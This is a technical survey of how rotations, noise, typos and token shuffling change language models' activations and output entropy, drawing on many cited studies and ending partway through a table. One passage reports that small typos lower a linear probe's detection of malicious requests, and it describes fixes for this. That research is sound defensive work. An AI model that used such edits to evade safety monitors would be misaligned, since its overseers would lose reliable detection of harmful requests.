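Rotating the queries and keys by the same matrix, after the model has added position information, does not change the attention scores, and the weights need no adjustment. The scores are dot products between query and key vectors, and rotating both vectors together preserves their dot product. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact in its proof that a transformer can run entirely on rotated activations.

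Reordering the hidden units of an MLP and rearranging the weights on both sides to match also leaves its output unchanged for every input. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) study this symmetry in *Independence Tests for Language Models* because someone who copies a model could use such a reordering to disguise where it came from.

A practical system can approximate this symmetry. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, hide prompts from a cloud provider by secretly permuting the vocabulary and transforming the weights to match. The vocabulary permutation alone would leave entropy unchanged, but they also add noise, so the match is approximate, and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model loses between 0.0% and 3.5% accuracy.

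### Which operations commute with which maps

An operation commutes with a map if applying the map before or after the operation gives the same result.

| Operation | Any rotation | Coordinate permutation |
|---|---|---|
| RMS normalisation without gains | yes | yes |
| LayerNorm without gains | no | yes |
| Elementwise nonlinearity, such as GELU | no | yes |

RMS normalisation divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and a rotation does not change that length. The learned gains multiply each coordinate separately, which generally breaks the symmetry, so the first step in building the matched version of a model is to fold the gains into the next weight matrix.

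LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Rotating before this step can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, centring (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all zeros, which a rotation leaves unchanged. But if a rotation first turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0), centring gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A permutation gives the same result before or after centring, because reordering the entries does not change their mean.

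ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative entries to zero, shows why the last row differs between columns. Applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and then rotating by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. If we swap the two entries instead of rotating, we get (0, 1) whether we apply ReLU before or after the swap.

A rotation matched by changes to the weights can leave the whole model's output unchanged, even though GELU and LayerNorm don't commute with it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and the output weights restore it afterwards. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) rewrite LayerNorm as centring followed by RMS normalisation, then absorb the centring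 and the gains into neighbouring layers. They use these symmetries to align separately trained GPT-2 models, and loss then stays low along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Before alignment, a coordinate in one model need not correspond to the same coordinate in the other.

### Comparing rotation with noise

Rotating an activation by θ towards a random direction is equivalent, after normalisation, to adding noise of strength ρ = tan θ. For example, a 45-degree rotation and noise with ρ = 1 both leave a component of 0.707 along the original direction. At the last layer of a model with RMS normalisation, the two perturbations should therefore affect entropy in nearly the same way, including by flattening the output distribution as a higher temperature would.

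Earlier in the model, the length of the residual vector matters. Noise with ρ = 1 makes the vector 1.41 times as long, so the outputs of later layers are smaller relative to it. A pure rotation preserves the vector's length, so those outputs keep their usual relative weight.

Rotations can also go past 90 degrees, which noise does only by chance, and the original signal then enters the logits with its sign reversed. The next table shows this for the swan distribution, assuming the new direction v adds nothing to the four logits.

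| Angle | Share of original vector | Probability of "cygnet" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.70 | 0.940 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.57 | 1.157 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 135° | −0.707 | 0.08 | 1.286 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.05 | 1.234 |

Entropy peaks at 90 degrees and then falls, while the prediction keeps getting worse. At 180 degrees, "cygnet" has gone from the most probable token to the least probable. These values are calculated rather than measured, and in a real model v would also change the logits.

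### Random rotations and permutations

A uniformly random rotation is an extremely harsh test. In d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and its randomly rotated version averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. About 95% of rotations turn the vector by between 88 and 92 degrees, and a cosine of 1/64 corresponds to noise with ρ = 64. A known rotation can be reversed, so the information still exists in principle, but later layers were trained on the original coordinates and can use almost none of it. Two models could both fail this test completely even if they differ greatly in how they handle a 30-degree rotation.

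If the entries average close to zero, shuffling all the coordinates changes an activation vector about as much as a random rotation does. Shuffling only a random fraction f of them changes it less. If no entry is much larger than the rest, the cosine between the original and shuffled vectors is roughly 1 − f, so shuffling 10% of the coordinates turns the vector by about 26 degrees and shuffling 29% turns it by about 45 degrees.

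When a vector has dominant entries, the effect of a shuffle depends heavily on whether those entries move. If one entry holds 90% of the squared length, shuffling all the others leaves the cosine at about 0.9 or above, but moving that entry to a position that held a small value takes the cosine close to zero. Such entries occur in practice. Drawing on earlier work, Guda (2026) notes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that training gives some coordinate axes statistics that differ from the rest. A study that shuffles coordinates should therefore report the angle for each vector as well as the fraction shuffled.

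### The direction of the turn

Rotating a hidden state by the same angle in different directions can have very different effects on the model's predictions. For a small change Δh in a hidden state h, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ΔhᵀFΔh, where F is the Fisher information matrix. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the leading eigenvectors of F as the directions in which a small change alters the predicted distribution most. Rotating h by a small angle of θ radians towards a perpendicular unit vector v gives Δh ≈ rθv, where r is the length of h, so the divergence grows with θ² and depends heavily on v.

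Rotating an activation in some directions can change the predictions a lot without changing entropy much. Suppose "bird" and "duck" start with equal probabilities, and a rotation raises the logit of "bird" and lowers that of "duck" by the same small amount. The distribution changes, but entropy stays the same to first order. By the covariance formula for small logit changes, if rotating towards v raises entropy, rotating towards −v usually lowers it. Averaging over random directions hides these effects because the increases and decreases tend to cancel.

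Guda rotated parts of the residual stream during generation to test the effects of different directions. The tests covered 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Guda first removed the prediction direction, which is the output-matrix row of the model's top token, then found the few directions along which activations vary most between prompts, then the next few, and treated everything else as a large remainder. Disrupting the first group changed the output immediately and often changed how the model framed the task. Disrupting the next group changed the output only several tokens later and left the framing intact. ΔH measured only at the next token could miss this delayed effect.

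Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, test rotation against addition more closely. In seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they rotated activations towards concept directions such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. They rotated the activation at every token, three-quarters of the way through each model, until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target between 0.1 and 0.7. For a vector that starts perpendicular to the concept direction, a target of 0.7 means rotating it by about 44 degrees.

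At high targets, rotating the activation vector at fixed length sharply raised perplexity on Wikipedia text. Adding the concept vector until the activation pointed in the same direction, without removing the extra length, raised perplexity much less. At a target of 0.7, lengthening the rotated vector by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. So a rotation can do more harm than an addition that turns the vector by the same angle, at least towards these directions.

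Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that at a fixed length, the concept displaces other information the model needs. Alternatively, later layers may respond badly to the unfamiliar direction, and a longer vector would make their additions relatively smaller. Under either explanation, length need not encode the concept. Linear classifiers identified the concepts about as well from activations scaled to unit length as from the original activations, but did little better than chance when given only the lengths.

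### Orthogonal noise on embeddings

Researchers can also approximate a rotation by adding noise and removing its component along the vector. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) compared this orthogonal noise with isotropic noise on token embeddings. Both types reduced Vicuna-13B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to everyday instructions, at similar values of the standard deviation σ. This is expected because the removed component is so small. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, it makes up on average 1/4,096 of the noise's squared length.

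Noise purely along the embedding needed a much larger σ to lower the score. But at equal σ in 4,096 dimensions, isotropic noise is typically about 64 times as long as noise along a single direction, so this result alone does not show that direction matters more than length. A fair comparison would use noise of equal length.

With orthogonal noise at σ = 0.05, Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score fell from 51 to 48.9, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, fell from 38.3 to 36.8. These small losses probably understate the effect of the noise on a single run, because Hase and colleagues ran ten noisy copies of each prompt, chose each of the first 20 output tokens by majority vote, and generated the rest of the answer from the clean prompt.

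### Typos as rotations

Ordinary typing errors also turn activations by large angles. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 100 prompts and compared the activations with those for the clean text. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and chose typos that did not change the word's token count. At the altered token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with little change in length and no consistent trend across layers. By the tangent rule, noise with ρ between about 0.9 and 1.5 produces the same rotation.

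Part of this rotation is expected because the typo puts a different token at that position. How fast the change fades is more informative. About ten tokens after the typo, the change was less than 15% of its original size. In Llama's final layer, a typo rotated the activation by only 4.7 degrees at the token that ends the user's turn, ten tokens later.

For comparison, the activations for two different prompts differed by 34.6 degrees on average at this end-of-turn token. *Latent Undertow* gives 43 to 56 degrees for this token in its discussion, but those angles are for the altered token.

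Distance from the edit explains much of the variation. Changing a final question mark, one token before the end of the turn, moved the end-of-turn activation by 7.9 degrees when the replacement was a full stop and 26.4 degrees when it was a slash. In a short prompt, the effect of an edit has few tokens over which to fade. Changing the question to "What is the capital of Crance?", along with a few other small edits, turned the activation by 44.2 degrees. Llama still answered "Paris", after suggesting that the user had meant France.

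These rotations matter for probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets to detect malicious requests from Llama's end-of-turn activation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts, but 85.4% after an average of 3.3 character edits per prompt. A more complex classifier at the same position lost about as much, while probes that combined activations from the whole user turn lost at most 0.5 percentage points.

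Reading the activation further from the typos also helped. Adding a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and retraining the probe to read at its end cut the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. The suffix did not reduce the loss on datasets that the probe had not seen in training, where the edits lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. However, it raised detection on clean prompts from those datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%.

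David and colleagues did not measure output entropy, and a probe's errors do not show that the model's own predictions failed. The edits did affect those predictions, however. Another language model judged 594 pairs of responses to clean and edited prompts, including prompts with a typo in every second word. It judged that the model had interpreted both prompts as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but that the responses were substantively equivalent in only 76.6%. The rapid fading means that ΔH could be large just after a typo and close to zero ten tokens later, so an entropy experiment should report the distance from the edit with the result.

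## Changing the order of tokens

Shuffling a prompt keeps the same tokens but changes which come last and which are adjacent. The effect on entropy depends heavily on where the shuffling happens. Reordering the last few tokens can change a prediction completely, while reordering tokens hundreds of positions back usually changes it little.

### Ways to reorder a prompt

The table shows four kinds of reordering for the sentence "A young swan is a". Its five tokens ("A" and "a" are different tokens) form four neighbouring pairs and ten pairs in total.

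| Method | Example | Neighbours kept, of 4 | Pairs in the wrong order, of 10 | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | is A swan a young | 0 | 5 | young |
| Shuffle within windows of two | young A is swan a | 0 | 2 | a |
| Reversal | a is swan young A | 0 | 10 | A |
| Document rotation | swan is a A young | 3 | 6 | young |

Document rotation moves everything before a randomly chosen token to the end of the text. Researchers at Facebook tried it in 2019 as one of several training tasks for BART, a model that learns to restore damaged text. Rotation keeps almost all neighbouring tokens together but can put more pairs of tokens in the wrong order than a full shuffle does.

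Some studies instead vary how much they change the order. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) draws each new order with a probability that depends on how many pairs are in the wrong order. A single setting, θ, adjusts the result from the original order through local and full shuffling to reversal. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, cut prompts of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. The BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the original, was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of four and 0.03 with single tokens.

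Reordering a whole prompt makes ΔH hard to interpret because the last token may change, and the model would then be predicting what follows a different token. It is better to shuffle only the earlier tokens and leave the final ones in place, or to add a fixed continuation after the shuffled prompt. It is also better to shuffle the token IDs directly, because converting shuffled tokens back to text and tokenizing it again may merge some neighbouring pieces into new tokens.

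Matching tokens is easier with document rotation because every token except the one at the join keeps the same predecessor. The tokens now at the front lose the opening as context, so entropy there will probably rise. The opening now follows the text it introduces, which may make it easier to predict.

### How a transformer represents order

Attention by itself ignores the order of earlier tokens, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Without position information, a one-layer transformer would make the same final prediction for "A young swan is a" and "young A swan is a". A second layer could distinguish the two sentences. Under causal attention, "young" can attend to "A" only when "A" comes first, so the vector for "young" after the first layer differs between them.

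Most models also encode position explicitly. GPT-2 uses position vectors, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Rotating both by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. For example, at 0.1 radians per position, the rotations for positions 3 and 5 differ by 0.2 radians, as do those for positions 103 and 105. Real models use many rotation speeds at once.

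The last token has a special role in this design because a shuffle that changes it also replaces the embedding that starts the final position's residual stream. Nearby words also tend to constrain grammar more than distant ones, so even an ideal predictor would rely on them heavily.

### Near and distant tokens

The prompt "After a long winter by the frozen lake, the biologist wrote that a young swan is a" has an obvious continuation, "cygnet". That continuation is still obvious when the opening is shuffled to give "lake the After frozen winter a long by, the biologist wrote that a young swan is a", so entropy probably changes little. Shuffling the last four words instead might make the prompt end in "wrote that a swan a young is". Many words could follow that, so entropy would probably rise. The same four words could also be reordered as "is a young swan". A full stop is then a likely next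 token, and entropy could fall even though "cygnet" no longer fits.

Early experiments suggested that distant word order has almost no effect on model performance. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Local word order mattered only within the most recent 20 tokens, and shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) found a similar limit for transformers by shuffling the first 256 tokens of 512-token passages. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), shuffling text more than 2,000 tokens away even lowered perplexity slightly.

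More recent models do use the order of distant tokens, but only weakly. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured perplexity on 30-token passages, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. One experiment shuffled only the tokens in one band of distances, such as 65 to 128 tokens back, and left everything nearer intact. The harm per shuffled token was positive at every distance tested, up to about 1,000 tokens, but fell roughly as d^(−1.3), where d is the distance. At that rate, doubling the distance cuts the harm per token by about 60%. Each band was twice as wide as the one before, so shuffling a whole band would still do about 80% as much harm as shuffling the next nearer band.

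The same study's main result is a slower decline, close to 1/d, across ten collections of written and spoken text. The comparison text had its whole context shuffled, including the nearest tokens, so the 1/d curve describes how much a model gains from longer ordered context, not how much harm comes from moving distant tokens. When Barenholtz shuffled whole sentences but kept the order of words within them, the harm approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. What remained at long range came mostly from the content of the sentences.

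In *Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow*, Liao (2026) shuffled the beginning of Wikipedia passages and measured predictions for the intact tokens that followed. The table groups these tokens by how much of their context was shuffled. Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a model gives its predictions and how often those predictions are right.

| Model | Rise in NLL, up to 25% shuffled | Rise in NLL, over 75% shuffled | Calibration error, over 75% shuffled |
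|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 1.78 | 0.7% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.03 | 1.37 | 9.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.09 | 1.72 | 0.4% → 7.2% |

NLL is in nats per token. The large difference between the two NLL columns reflects both how many tokens are shuffled and how close they are to the token being predicted. When at most 25% of the context is shuffled, the nearest three-quarters is intact, but when over 75% is shuffled, the shuffled part can extend up to the predicted token.

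The last column gives indirect evidence about entropy. Liao attributes Qwen3's improved calibration to its overconfidence on the clean text. If that is right, shuffling lowered the model's confidence more than its accuracy, which suggests that entropy rose. For the other two models, calibration error alone does not show whether they became overconfident or underconfident, so the sign of ΔH is unclear.

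### Lost order and misleading order

Losing only the order of the context, like losing masked tokens, could not make an ideal predictor more certain on average. But shuffling also adds false information, as random replacement tokens do, because nothing marks the new order as noise.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, separated these two effects in the smallest GPT-2. They gave it 50 tokens of web text, treated the order of the last n tokens as unknown, and ran the model on every possible order, up to 5,040 orders for n = 7. They then combined the predictions either by weighting each order by the probability GPT-2 assigned it, which amounts to inferring the order, or by weighting all orders equally.

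| Tokens in unknown order | Perplexity, order inferred | Perplexity, all orders equal | True order ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 30.5 | 49.4 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 32.2 | 97.0 | 94.0% |
| 7 | 35.1 | 177.1 | 83.0% |

At n = 7, inferring the order raised NLL by only 0.15 nats, while weighting all orders equally raised it by 1.77. Accuracy at predicting the next token was 38.1% with the true order, 36.3% with the inferred order and 14.3% with equal weights. The words therefore carried nearly all the information, and most of the harm came from giving weight to implausible orders. However, GPT-2 does not do this inference in a single run. It took thousands of runs per prediction and a separate calculation to combine them.

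Shuffling can raise or lower entropy, as an example from the same study shows. The prompt is "Our Father, who art in Heaven, hallowed be thy", and GPT-2's tokenizer splits "hallowed" into two pieces. With the words in order, the most likely next token is "name". When Whitammer and colleagues averaged over all orders of the last four tokens, the distribution was quite flat, and the most likely token was "lowed", the second piece of "hallowed". In a quarter of those orders, the first piece comes last and makes the second very likely. GPT-2's entropy may well be low in those runs, even though "lowed" is not the next token in the original text. The averaged distribution is flat partly because predictions differ between runs, so its flatness does not mean that every run had high entropy.

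A whole sentence has too many possible orders to try them all, so Whitammer and colleagues cut each sentence in three to five places, rearranged the pieces, and kept the changes that made it more probable under GPT-2. On Wall Street Journal sentences, the resulting orders had an NLL of 5.19 nats per word, slightly lower than the 5.22 of the originals. The most probable order sometimes differed from the original, as when "This much-needed paper fills a gap in the literature" became "This paper fills a much-needed gap in the literature".

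Restoring a probable word order also recovered most of the accuracy that another model lost when words were shuffled. BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 83.7% on the original text, 65.5% with the words shuffled and 79.4% after the shuffled words were reordered.

Larger recent models can get a lot from unordered words without this help. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models reasoning traces for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the final answer. When the words of each trace were shuffled, accuracy was between 62% and 90%, depending on the model. Replacing the words with random ones drawn at their usual frequencies cut accuracy to between 0% and 2.7%. Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered it almost as much, to 1.3% for OLMo 3.1 32B and 3.3% for GPT-OSS 120B. Token shuffling scatters the pieces of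 words and numbers that word shuffling leaves whole. The task may also favour word shuffling, since a model can sometimes find an answer in a trace without following the argument.

### Expanding entropy around an average prediction

When a whole prompt is shuffled, positions in the two versions no longer correspond, but their average entropies are still comparable. Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, split this average into two parts. Let pᵢ be the model's prediction at position i, and let c be the average of the predictions at all positions, which they call the centre. Then

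average H(pᵢ) = H(c) − average KL(pᵢ‖c)

This is the same identity that gave the average ΔH from hiding a cue, with positions in place of cue values. With two positions, the average KL divergence is the JS divergence between the two predictions.

The next step expands the KL divergence into cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. Draw a token at random from pᵢ and let δ be its log-probability under c minus its log-probability under pᵢ. The mean of δ is −KL(pᵢ‖c). The mean of e^δ is Σ pᵢ × (c/pᵢ) = 1, so its logarithm is zero. By the definition of cumulants, this logarithm also equals

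κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 + …

where κ₁ is the mean of δ. Moving κ₁ to the other side gives, at temperature 1,

KL(pᵢ‖c) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 + …

Here κ₂ is the variance of δ, κ₃ measures its asymmetry, and κ₄ reflects how heavy its tails are. In the swan example, one position predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), with a JS divergence of 0.253 nats. The κ₂, κ₃ and κ₄ terms contribute 0.174, 0.071 and 0.015 nats, and the remaining terms subtract about 0.007. The variance term alone would therefore miss almost a third of the divergence.

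Viswanathan and Park computed cumulants for GPT-2 models of three sizes on prompts from Pile-10K, a sample of the Pile. To get predictions from intermediate layers, they used a tuned lens, a trained function that turns a layer's activations into a next-token distribution. The table gives values at layer 20 of GPT-2 Large for one scientific text.

| Cumulant | Original order | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
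| Second | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.62 | −0.13 |

Shuffling the tokens left the second cumulant almost unchanged but greatly reduced the third and fourth. With the original order, the higher cumulants rose through the middle layers, levelled off and then fell slightly near the last layer. When the tokens were shuffled, they stayed near zero in every layer. A simulation of the same quantities gave a fourth cumulant of −0.02 for the shuffled text instead of −0.13, so the exact values are less certain than the pattern.

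In ordered text, the gap between the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions also grew with depth, so later layers made the prediction at each position more distinct from the average. The same gap grew during training in Pythia 160M, a small model with published training checkpoints.

A smaller gap would raise average entropy if the centre's entropy stayed the same, but shuffling can change the centre too. The cumulants alone therefore do not show whether shuffling raises or lowers average entropy. The layer-by-layer comparison of ordered and shuffled text covers only a few prompts, and a tuned lens fitted to ordinary text may be less accurate on shuffled text.

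Viswanathan and colleagues studied a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt, roughly the number of independent directions in which its token vectors vary. Across 2,244 prompts, fully shuffling the tokens raised the average peak of this dimension in the early to middle layers. Intrinsic dimension also correlated strongly with average NLL across prompts, but that correlation does not measure how output entropy responds to shuffling.

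### Training on reordered text

A model trained only on ordinary text may fail on a new order that it could easily have learned. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) studied learning by training models from scratch on about 5 million tokens of Wall Street Journal text, with each sentence reordered by a fixed, reversible rule. Because the rules lose no information, the entropy of the language as a whole stays the same.

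What changes is the m-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token given only the m − 1 tokens before it:

H_m = Σ P(context) × H(next token | context)

where the sum runs over all contexts of m − 1 tokens. This is a property of the text, not of a model's output distribution. For m = 4, the estimates were as follows.

| Reordering | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.92 |
| Reversal | 2.98 |
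| Fixed shuffle within windows of 3 | 3.68 |
| Even positions first, then odd | 3.76 |
| Fixed shuffle within windows of 7 | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle of the whole sentence | 4.60 |

Reversal has little effect on m-local entropy, which is the entropy of blocks of m tokens minus the entropy of blocks of m − 1 tokens. Reading every block backwards changes neither of these entropies, apart from effects at sentence boundaries. The other rules have a larger effect because they separate words that help predict each other.

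Someya and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 124 versions of the text. Models did worse on versions with higher local entropy. At m = 4, a linear fit of performance to local entropy had an R² of 0.915 for transformers and 0.922 for LSTMs. The same relationship appeared in artificial languages whose local entropy could be calculated exactly. The researchers describe the result as correlational, since it does not identify how local uncertainty slows learning.

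A model already trained on ordinary text predicts reordered text much less accurately. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), a standard pretrained GPT-2 had a perplexity of 129 on ordinary text, 1,500 on partly reversed text, 3,903 on locally shuffled text and 6,143 on fully shuffled text. Partial reversal raised NLL by 2.45 nats per token, although reversed text is nearly as predictable from its local context as ordinary text. These scores cover the reordered tokens themselves, so they are not comparable with Liao's results for intact text after a shuffled beginning.

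O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, used retraining to measure how much information is in the order of distant words. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia text, with the 512 most distant tokens of context intact, shuffled or absent. The share of useful information that shuffling removes is

(L_shuffled − L_intact) / (L_absent − L_intact)

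where L is the NLL on new text. Shuffling all the distant words removed 41% of the information for predictions up to 256 tokens after the shuffled part, and 84% for predictions 256 to 512 tokens after it. Shuffling only the order of sentences removed 17% and 14%.

The 84% is a share of a small benefit, so it is consistent with the finding that distant order matters little. O'Connor and Andreas found that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Losing 84% of a benefit that size would raise cross-entropy by about 0.03 nats per token.

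## How a perturbation changes predictions from layer to layer

The entropy response at the output is one number for the whole network, so a typo that disrupts the first few layers could produce the same ΔH as one that disrupts only the last few. To find where a change arises, researchers compare the clean and perturbed runs layer by layer, or copy activations from the clean run into the perturbed run and check whether the prediction recovers.

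### The logit lens

A transformer normally turns only its last residual vector into probabilities. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, applies the same output step to the vectors at earlier layers. If x_ℓ is the residual vector after layer ℓ and W is the output matrix, the lens gives

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(x_ℓ))

The provisional next-token distribution at layer ℓ is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Its entropy is H_ℓ. Suppose that for the clean swan sentence H_ℓ is 1.386 nats at an early layer, 1.332 at a middle layer and 0.940 at the last, and that with a typo the values are 1.386, 1.386 and 1.332. ΔH is then 0, 0.054 and 0.392 nats, so most of the increase in entropy arises after the middle layer.

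The logit lens can mislead because training fits the output matrix only to the last layer's vectors. An earlier layer may hold the same information in directions that barely affect the matrix's output. The lens would then show a flat distribution even if the model's answer were already determined at that layer. The tuned lens, which Viswanathan and Park used on shuffled text, reduces this problem by training a separate linear map and offset for each layer. Normalisation also matters because, without it, a vector that only grew longer between two layers would look like a more confident prediction.

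A confident provisional prediction can also be wrong. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) compared pairs of nearly identical prompts and found that aligned models favored the wrong answer somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, before late layers corrected it. Experiments that transplanted activations in 17 models supported this account. A perturbation that weakened the late correction could therefore change the answer while leaving the middle layers almost unchanged.

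### Widening and narrowing the set of candidates

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes H_ℓ at every layer and calls the resulting series an entropy profile. It interprets a rise from one layer to the next as the model widening its set of candidate tokens, and a fall as the model narrowing it. The paper writes this change between two layers of one run as ΔH, the same symbol used here for the entropy response, which compares two runs at the same layer.

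To test the interpretation, Ali and colleagues defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that holds at least 60% of the probability. By this definition, the clean swan distribution has one candidate, and an even spread over four tokens has three. The rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates ranged from 0.74 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates, which supports the idea that the model adjusts one set instead of starting again at each layer.

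The correlations appear to come from a single prompt, which asked whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year. They also allow exceptions. In the earlier example, spreading 0.05 of probability over 50,000 improbable tokens raises entropy sharply, but "cygnet" remains the only candidate.

Ali and colleagues then compared 12 GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, using an empty prompt. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually as the predictions narrowed. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. Models in the same family had similar entropy profiles when depth was measured as a fraction of the total number of layers. High entropy in a middle layer is therefore normal for Llama, and only a comparison with the same model's clean run can show whether a perturbation raised it.

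A simple classifier identified a model's family from its profile with an F1 score of 98 out of 100. It identified the model's size group with a score of 96, so the profiles don't depend only on family. Because there were only 12 models and the data was split randomly, the classifier may also have learned to recognise individual models.

The full profile contains information that the final entropy lacks. For Gemma 2 2B, a classifier distinguished three types of task with an AUC of 0.90 using every layer, but 0.77 using only the last. Some prompts contained stories with scrambled words, but only as a control, and Ali and colleagues do not report how scrambling changed the profile.

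One experiment perturbed the models directly by skipping layers. For each multiple-choice question, it removed the layers where entropy rose most, the layers where it fell most, or random layers. In the Llama models, removing the single layer with the largest rise cut accuracy to chance. Removing the layers with the largest rises also did more harm than removing those with the largest falls in three of the four Gemma models, but the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse. The Llama result does not prove that accuracy depends on widening the candidate set, because the removed layer may do something else that later layers need.

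### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer change the entropy of the model's output but hardly affect which tokens are most likely. Researchers had already named them entropy neurons when *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they work.

An active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. For entropy neurons this vector is long, but it points almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. The smallest GPT-2 has about 12 such directions out of 768. The neuron adds almost nothing to the logits directly, but it lengthens the residual stream vector. Normalisation then shrinks the logits, which raises entropy, as it does when noise lengthens the vector at the last layer. Unlike noise, the neuron doesn't change the logits randomly, so the tokens keep their order.

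Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron at its average activation and measuring the change in loss, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

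Entropy neurons seem to protect against confident mistakes. When a prompt repeats a passage, GPT-2 becomes much more certain during the second copy. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron at its average activation in the first copy, and entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Its activity depended on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict what followed it. A typo that broke the repetition could therefore affect entropy both by removing evidence for the next token and by making this neuron less active.

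The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies. If a perturbation removes useful context, these neurons may contribute to the change in entropy by moving the prediction towards or away from those frequencies.

Later work supports the role of normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), switching off the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither. But in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), switching off entropy neurons changed whether models answered from the prompt or from stored knowledge more often than switching off random neurons did. Rescaling the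 logits cannot change which token ranks first, so these neurons may do more than that, at least when the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge.

### Six text perturbations at three levels

Chan and colleagues traced perturbations from the output back to hidden states and attention heads. They used 300 WikiText-2 sequences, four sizes of GPT-2, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured output divergence between generated texts, not probability distributions, as the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2, which had a mean NLL of 3.917 nats on clean text.

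| Perturbation | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% | Output divergence at 5% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
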